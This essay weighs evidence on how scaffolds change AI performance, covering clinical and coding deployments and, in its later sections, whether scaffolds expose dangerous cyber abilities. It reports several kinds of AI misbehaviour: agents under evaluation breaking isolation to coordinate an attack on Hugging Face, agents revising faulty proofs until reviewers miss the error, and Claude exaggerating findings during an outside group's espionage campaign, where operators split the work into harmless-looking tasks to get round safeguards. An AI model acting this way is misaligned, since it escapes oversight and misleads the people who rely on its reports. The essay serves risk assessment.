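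In the broadest comparison, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the accuracy and price of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which includes benchmarks in programming, science, web browsing and other fields. Most benchmarks had both a specialist scaffold and a generalist one in which the model performs every action by writing Python. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so such a change is worth roughly two years of progress. A typical change has a much smaller effect. On GAIA, switching to the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

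According to the same analysis, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Predicting each score from the benchmark and the price of the run accounted for about 52% of the variation after adjustment, and adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. This seems to contradict *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance and the model for 2.7%.

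The two analyses measure different things. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tried to explain whether each run solved its task, which depends mostly on the task and on chance, so even the choice of model appears unimportant. Gundlach and colleagues explained whole benchmark scores, in which much of that chance averages out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also used three capable coding scaffolds, while the leaderboard compared specialists with one generalist. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results depend on that baseline and that a baseline without tools would have made many scaffolds look far better. Most of the specialist scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether the scaffold is good or the benchmark is easy. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the guidance of Gundlach and colleagues, who call the work a first pass. A share of variance applies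 only to the models, scaffolds and tasks sampled, so neither study settles whether scaffolds matter more than models in general.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss savings in cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 solved nearly the same share of tasks in every scaffold, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another. A customer could halve the bill by switching scaffolds, without getting a more capable assistant. For GLM-5.3, the choice of scaffold hardly changed the cost.

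### Scaffolds built to fit a test

A strong model can write a scaffold for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave "builder" models a sample of questions, with answers, from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. The sample was 5% of the size of the full test set. Each builder wrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, tried it on the sample and revised it. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 accuracy without a scaffold. Over 57 runs with different scaffolds, the mean was 0.763, a gain of 0.275. Every run beat the unaided model, and the best reached 0.912. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 0.619 without a scaffold.

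A cheap model thus overtook a more expensive one without any change to its weights. But the builders often discovered that ordinary code could answer the questions. In the runs for which Qian and colleagues had a record of how each answer was produced, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of the questions on one of the four tests, on average. In one run, code or fixed rules answered practically all the questions on all four tests, with an average accuracy of 0.879, and GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing. That system solved those tests well, but its score is no evidence that the model could keep track of what people believe in a new setting.

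Some of the gain was of a different kind. On the test that was hardest to reduce to rules, the scaffolds mostly left the questions to the model but still raised its accuracy by giving it clearer instructions and enforcing the answer format. GPT-5.4-mini also improved by about 0.17 to 0.22 when it built its own scaffold.

A scaffold that closely fits one kind of task may lower performance on others. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve a scaffold for three classification tasks, including predicting criminal charges from legal cases. They then applied the scaffold to three new datasets, one of which contained bank customers' queries, each with exactly one correct category. The scaffold selected its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For the bank queries, it selected a prompt that allowed several answers, which suited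 court cases with multiple charges. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the model returned two categories and got the question wrong.

### Reliability and coverage

Like training, a scaffold might elicit an existing ability or create a new one. To investigate this, Kim and colleagues separate reliability, the average success rate on a single attempt, from coverage (pass@k), the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k attempts.

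If a system solves a particular task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If a better scaffold raises the single-attempt rate to 50%, the chance over ten attempts rises to 99.9%. The scaffold makes success on the first attempt five times as likely, but the model could already solve the task for someone who was willing to keep trying and could recognise a correct answer.

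The same calculation does not work on an average over many tasks. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the first system solves 10% of tasks and the second solves 50%. With ten attempts, the first solves about 65%, while the second still solves 50%. Readers can't tell from a single score which kind of system produced it.

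Kim and colleagues found a reversal of this sort in the legal test. They compared a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the improved scaffold with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in a basic one. On a single attempt the small model led by 16 points. By 11 attempts the larger model was ahead, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the cases, against 56% for the small model. With its original scaffold, the small model had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the improved one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. About 21 of the 25 points that the improved scaffold added to the small model's single-attempt score came from cases the model could already solve.

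Coverage can grow more when a scaffold changes what information reaches the model. HotpotQA contains questions that need evidence from more than one article, and one of them required the article on George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never retrieved that article in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched instead for what the first search had identified. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, two improved scaffolds raised coverage of the hard tasks from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

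On hard HotpotQA questions, though, the improvement was mostly in reliability. Kim and colleagues repeated the optimisation with more emphasis on hard questions, using a model with 8 billion weights. Its single-attempt success on those questions rose to 59.3%, compared with 59.5% for a model with 32 billion weights in the original scaffold. After 128 attempts, however, the smaller model had solved 73.2% of the hard questions and the larger one 78.0%. At least on this test, someone who needs one dependable answer would gain almost as much from the optimised scaffold as from the larger model, but the larger model would still solve more questions for someone who can make many attempts and check the results.

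## What benefits come from deploying existing models better?

The argument for deployment work starts from the premise that most of the value of current models is still unrealised. Benchmark gains can't establish that, because a system may score higher without helping anyone. Better evidence comes from cases in which people kept the same model, changed how they used it and measured the results. Such cases are rare. New models arrive every few months, so most longer studies mix the effect of better deployment with that of better models.

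### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda added a language model to its electronic medical record. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for its comments, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

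In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version, AI Consult, which runs automatically. Each time a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt that includes local guidelines. The answer appears as a green, yellow or red light. Green means the model found no problem, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Penda did not fine-tune the model, and the clinician makes every decision.

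*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% and 57%.

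The main period followed a disappointing first month. AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda knew which warnings they would have received. That month, both groups ended 35–40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, which suggests that clinicians who saw the warnings often did nothing about them. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that answers came too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds and adjusted the prompt so that the tool stopped calling for tests the clinics didn't have. Colleagues coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and Penda told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among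 clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so a stronger model can't explain the improvement. Practice may explain some of it, and the margins of error are wide. The first-month result for treatment, for example, is compatible with anything from an 11% reduction to a 3% increase. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The comparison is still a fairly direct example of unrealised value, because the model's advice was available from the first day but clinicians used it much less until Penda changed the software and their working habits.

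### Better notes and uncertain benefits for patients

Nobody has yet shown that fewer errors in the notes lead to healthier patients, though they eventually should. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a randomised trial of almost the same tool, again with GPT-4o, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without it and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the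 plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups drew their patients from a different mix of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but leaves out that the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. It also quotes an estimate by Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Treatment rarely fails in primary care, so even a useful tool can prevent few failures. Agweyu and colleagues think any benefit is probably modest. The tool reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents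 per patient and cost about 4 cents per patient to run, not including the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The trial also found that clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 28% of cases. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

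A study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt that better notes mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics in Kano examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, as the reviewers in Nairobi had, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

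The health workers in Kano overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. But the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the health workers were barely better than chance at picking the good ones. One possible cause is that the model had only the health worker's notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

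### A workbench for mathematicians

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's scaffold of the same name for mathematical research. The system runs on commercially available Gemini models with no special training. A coordinating agent first agrees on a precise question with the mathematician and divides the project into goals. Separate agents then search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, often in parallel. Other agents review each report, and a line of work counts as finished only when every reviewer approves.

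Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, without letting the developers see the questions. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. The 23 included three that no earlier system had solved. In May 2026 this was the highest score of any system tested, though newer models have since passed it.

Not all of the 29-point gain came from the scaffold. Epoch's usual test gives a model a Python interpreter and a limited number of tokens. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem, no token limit, and access to Gemini Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning system. It also beat Deep Think on DeepMind's own set of 100 research problems, but Deep Think got only a single call in that comparison. Isolating the scaffold's effect would require giving the base model a similar budget, for instance by letting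 it make many attempts and check them.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of questions in group theory. A presentation describes a group by generators and relations between them. The problem asks whether every finite group has a presentation that stops describing a finite group if any one relation is removed. The system produced a proof, but one of its reviewers found a gap. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes, and he then generalised the result.

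Another user, Semon Rezchikov, obtained a lemma that essentially settled a technical question in his research. He also valued finding out quickly that a different approach didn't work, since he "could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there". But these are selected successes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective, and they don't give a success rate. They also report that agents sometimes revise a faulty proof until the reviewers can no longer detect the error, which makes the proof harder for a mathematician to check.

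### From code to finished software

Software offers far more data than medicine or mathematics. The measured benefits shrink as the measure moves from individual tasks to finished products.

METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings on these tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. The person with the largest saving typically ran more than two agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. This suggests a large benefit from using the same product differently, but they also did different work.

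METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true gain in productivity. The estimates of how long work would take without AI were usually higher than the staff's own. People also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. In a sample of eight completed pieces of work from one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. Coding is also only part of the job. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half gets 2.5 times as much done.

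The best evidence from a whole company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for other trends, they compared these changes with those of developers whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months.

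Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it. But the gain barely appeared in older parts of the codebase, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

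The effect on quality is unclear. At this company, the share of changes that developers later had to undo or repair stayed flat. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that coding agents increased warnings from automatic code checks by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. Complex code may take years to cause problems, so a flat repair rate over a few months is only weak evidence that quality held up.

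Across the wider industry, much of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four.

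Their explanation is that writing code is one stage in a chain, and people still do much of the reviewing and releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that X is the amount of code, H is human effort on the later stages, both start at 1, and both carry equal weight. Finished output is then

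Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling the code and putting 50% more human effort into the later stages raises finished output by 68%. On this model, a firm with plenty of AI-written code gains much more from improving review than from generating code faster.

### Unrealised value or limits of the models?

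AI can be widely used and still raise output only slightly. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which draws on more than 30 million GitHub commits, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. It estimates that this use raises output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%.

Supporters of premise 1 can attribute such a gap to poor deployment, while sceptics can attribute it to models that aren't good enough. One way to test these explanations is to look for cases where changing the deployment, but not the model, closes part of the gap. Penda's changes appear to have done this for errors in clinical notes. In Kano, better information closed only a small part of the gap, which suggests limits in the model, although a better prompt or a different way of presenting the advice might have helped.

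Some of the gap in software has a third cause. If reviewers are overloaded, the firm has to reorganise its work, which a scaffold can't do. If people don't want another app, neither better deployment nor a stronger model will make the extra code valuable. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. The premise that current models hold unrealised value therefore seems right, but the word "most" is much harder to defend. Every measured gain in these studies shrinks on the way to patients or customers, and part of what remains depends on slow changes that have little to do with AI.

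### How much would have come from waiting?

Better models can also make deployment work obsolete, as Forethought pointed out about older translation software. How much this matters depends on how soon the next model arrives and how much of the same benefit it brings by itself. Suppose deployment work adds a benefit b each month, a new model arrives after T months, and that model alone would supply a fraction f of the same benefit. Over H months, someone who did nothing but wait would miss

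bT + (1 − f)b(H − T).

If a new model arrives after six months and the horizon is two years, waiting for it loses 40% of the total benefit when f is 0.8 and 85% when f is 0.2.

For Penda, f is probably low. A new model would not have persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit or to act on warnings. Penda also built the tool to switch models easily, so a stronger model would add to the earlier work instead of replacing it. Agweyu and colleagues do expect newer models to reason better. But if the physicians' ratings are right, using the tool in all of Penda's clinics would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year, and waiting six months would mean missing half of that benefit.

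In mathematics, f looks much higher. Newer models passed the co-mathematician's FrontierMath score within months, so the scaffold's advantage on hard problems with definite answers was short-lived. Its shared workspace and record of failed attempts may stay useful for longer, because they help a mathematician direct and check the work whichever model does it.

Software falls in between. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on coding followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that stronger models produced much of the gain. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, and adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%. Those agents needed new scaffolds as well as better models, so the studies can't separate the two contributions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, three new frontier models came out during the rollout,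 and the records don't show which model a developer was using, so the growth in output could reflect growing skill, better models or both. If skill accounts for much of it, a firm that waits for a better model will still need months of practice once the model arrives, as well as more reviewers.

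## Can later scaffolding expose dangerous abilities that tests missed?

People who want to do harm can use the same kinds of improvement that help clinicians and programmers. This casts doubt on the premise that catastrophic danger comes mainly from models stronger than today's. A developer may judge a model safe after testing it with the prompts, tools and scaffolds available before release, but a better scaffold built later by someone else may bring out an ability that the tests missed. The developer can still restrict or withdraw the model if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall copies of published weights.

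Better scaffolds can follow a model's release quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described how ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested whether the model could act on its own. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent scaffold, told ARC Evals that this description had inspired him. ARC Evals thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, but it omitted full transcripts and a detailed account of its own agents' strengths and weaknesses from a later report. A good safety test needs the best available scaffold, but publishing that scaffold lets others use it too.

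The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what the same weights could do with better elicitation. Let C(w, e) be the performance of weights w under elicitation e, which includes the prompts, tools, scaffold, any light fine-tuning and the number of tokens the model may use. If testers use e₀, and the best method anyone has at time t is eₜ, then

elicitation gap at time t = C(w, eₜ) − C(w, e₀).

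Tests may miss some of a model's dangerous abilities before release if the testers lack time, money or skill. More careful testing can find more of these abilities, but it can't cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Why a rare success can matter

An assistant that fixes one bug in a hundred is of little use to a programmer, but a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who needs to break into any one of many poorly protected systems. At that rate, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

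The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to study the cost of repeated attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's largest budget, runs cost about $10 each on average. If 1% of such runs succeeded, each success would cost about $1,000. That is too much to pay for a routine bug fix, but a serious criminal could afford it.

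Small tests can easily miss abilities at this level. A model with a 1% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Even a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has a 6% chance of failing all ten.

Repeated attempts help most when failures take little time and have few consequences, and when successes are easy to recognise. Searching a copy of software for flaws meets these conditions. Attacking a monitored network doesn't, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. In a laboratory, one attempt can take weeks and fail for no obvious reason, so a 1% success rate is much less useful there.

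### The same model with a larger budget

AISI and Irregular compared the same models at different budgets, which separates the effect of elicitation from the effect of new training. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to track the history, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to change the result of a risk assessment.

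AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by time horizon, here the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) where an agent has to carry out a whole 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could finish the attack with a larger budget.

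A scaffold determines whether a model can use a large token budget, for instance through compaction. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from scaffold design and how much from the models. Older models gained less from large budgets in the same type of scaffold, so giving a weak model more tokens may reveal little.

The effect also depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Cyber tasks often allow this, so the elicitation gap is probably larger there than in many other fields.

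Newer models still did much better on the same range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared models with up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers a later AISI update in which one model finished the attack in six of ten attempts. That model also completed an industrial control range that Mythos Preview had failed to complete in April.

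These ranges have no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply to small, weakly defended networks, and AISI does not claim that they extend to well-defended ones.

### Can older models find the same software flaws?

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. The restriction achieves less if older models in good scaffolds can find the same flaws. Several security researchers tested this with flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

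In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight small, cheap models, most with published weights. He gave each model only the relevant code and asked it to look for problems. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

After a reader's criticism, Fort also showed six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Most of them still reported a flaw, and only one judged both versions correctly every time. A system that raised so many false alarms would need another way to check its findings. In Fort's test, a person had also already chosen the code for the models to examine.

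Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* made the task harder by giving five models, including Opus 4.6, a whole file and a simple instruction to find the vulnerability. For the OpenBSD flaw, none produced a fully correct finding in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying the right function every time but making it the main finding only once. A forum post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, cites this experiment to argue that Fort did not show a cheap model could search a large codebase from a naive prompt.

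More elaborate scaffolds did better. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, with many parallel attempts and a second pass to filter out weak findings. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reports using his own scaffold to reproduce Mythos's findings and discover previously unknown flaws in widely used software. He used Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.1.

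The new discoveries are better evidence than the reproductions, because someone who already knows where a flaw is may steer the search towards it, even unintentionally. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) adds that AISLE, Fort's company, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE says it uses a range of models. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security products or services and benefit if customers believe that the system around the model matters.

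Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the choice of model seems to matter more in the later stages. Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 environments with known flaws, and the benchmark's creators verified the results. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next steps towards a working attack. Fort likewise found that small models could reason about an attack but did not find the most inventive step in Mythos's solution, although he gave them no tools.

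Scaffolding seems to have given slightly older models much of Mythos's ability to find flaws, but less of its ability to exploit them. Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so these tests are poor evidence that a scaffold could do the same for a model from several years ago.

### Misuse by outsiders and behaviour in groups

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group had built its own framework around Claude Code, divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and pretended to be doing defensive security testing.

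The operators could not change Claude's weights, so the campaign is a real example of outsiders turning an existing model into a more dangerous system. But it doesn't measure the elicitation gap, because nobody compared it with what the same people could have done using a simpler setup. Claude also sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could detect it and ban the accounts because the model ran on Anthropic's servers.

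Published weights remove that possibility. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* points out that individuals can download an open-weight model and use it to look for vulnerabilities without a frontier company monitoring them. It also mentions a researcher who has already used one such model, Kimi K3, to find new vulnerabilities.

Tests of single agents may also miss what many agents do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. The incident shows that a group of agents can create a communication channel that a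 test of a single agent wouldn't include, but it doesn't show how many would have attacked alone. It also isn't an example of a later scaffold exposing a missed ability in a released model, because these models were under test.

Agents can benefit from each other's work without communicating directly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, describes one model saving time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in a target system. Testers who give every agent a clean system would miss this advantage.

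### A laboratory trial with novices

Some evidence from biology weighs against the objection. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

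The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and there was no sign of the large benefit one might expect from high scores on biology benchmarks.

Other results were slightly more favourable to the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

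So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Before it began, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The internet group's actual success rate was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI chat in mid-2025 didn't make novices highly capable, but it is weak evidence that AI chat gave them no help.

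The trial also doesn't measure what a better scaffold could add. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see techniques performed. Better interfaces or tools might help with some of these problems. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk or the effects of adding scaffolds and tools.

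In this trial, limited hands-on skill and slow experiments held people back, and the cyber tests have no equivalent obstacles. Later scaffolding will therefore probably expose dangerous cyber abilities sooner than biological ones, but how much it could eventually help a novice in a laboratory is unknown.

### Allowing for gains that come later

The main reply to the objection is that safety assessments can account for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues, whose survey introduced the compute-equivalent gain, recommend testing dangerous abilities with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound. They also recommend a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

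Suppose testers expect danger at level D, and later enhancements could multiply a model's effective level by a factor g. The developer should then act at

D / g.

As an invented example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at the capability level reached with 1,000 units of training computation, and later enhancements are worth a tenfold increase in computation. The developer should then apply safeguards at 100 units. A model trained with 300 units appears to be well below the danger level, but later enhancements could make it equivalent to one trained with 3,000. If enhancements turn out to be worth a thirtyfold increase instead, even a model trained with 90 units, which needed no safeguards under this rule, could become equivalent to one trained with 2,700.

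The same calculation works with time horizons. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7. If danger began at a horizon of 21 hours, a developer that tested only with the smaller budget should act when the measured horizon reaches 3 hours. A developer that tested with 50 million tokens would need a smaller buffer, since its results would already include this gain and the factor g needs to cover only gains the tests left out.

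Developers can build a buffer into their scoring. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated an evaluation threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This makes a test more likely to pick up a rare or unreliable ability, but it doesn't show how much better later scaffolds will be.

### How large should the buffer be?

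SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, supported an attempt to forecast g because it wanted to know how dangerous open or stolen models might become as people kept finding ways to enhance them. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected published compute-equivalent gains, adjusted them to represent an average task, and grouped them into the same five types that Davidson and colleagues used.

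Because the gains overlap, Lifland and colleagues did not simply multiply them. They put the five types in order of size, from C₀ to C₄, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

Their estimates for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for choosing solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, while simply multiplying them would give about 860 million. The total therefore depends heavily on how well the methods combine, and the value of 0.6 is a guess.

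Fitting a line to the totals over time gave an increase of about tenfold a year. Replacing 0.6 with other plausible values gave increases from about 4-fold to 40-fold a year, so a buffer covering two years would be between 16-fold and 1,600-fold. Lifland and colleagues caution against taking the central figure too seriously and conclude that the existing data are insufficient.

A tenfold annual gain seems too high for a current model, because the trend does not hold running costs constant and current models already include many of these enhancements. Gains from enhancing the same model should also shrink eventually. Lifland and colleagues write that no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. METR's finding that Claude Code did not noticeably outperform a simple loop suggests that g may be close to 1 for some coding tasks once a model has a competent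 scaffold. But AISI's results show that g can be much larger for cyber tasks when tests use a small budget. Developers would do better to estimate g separately for each kind of danger than to use one figure for an average task.

### What companies and the EU require

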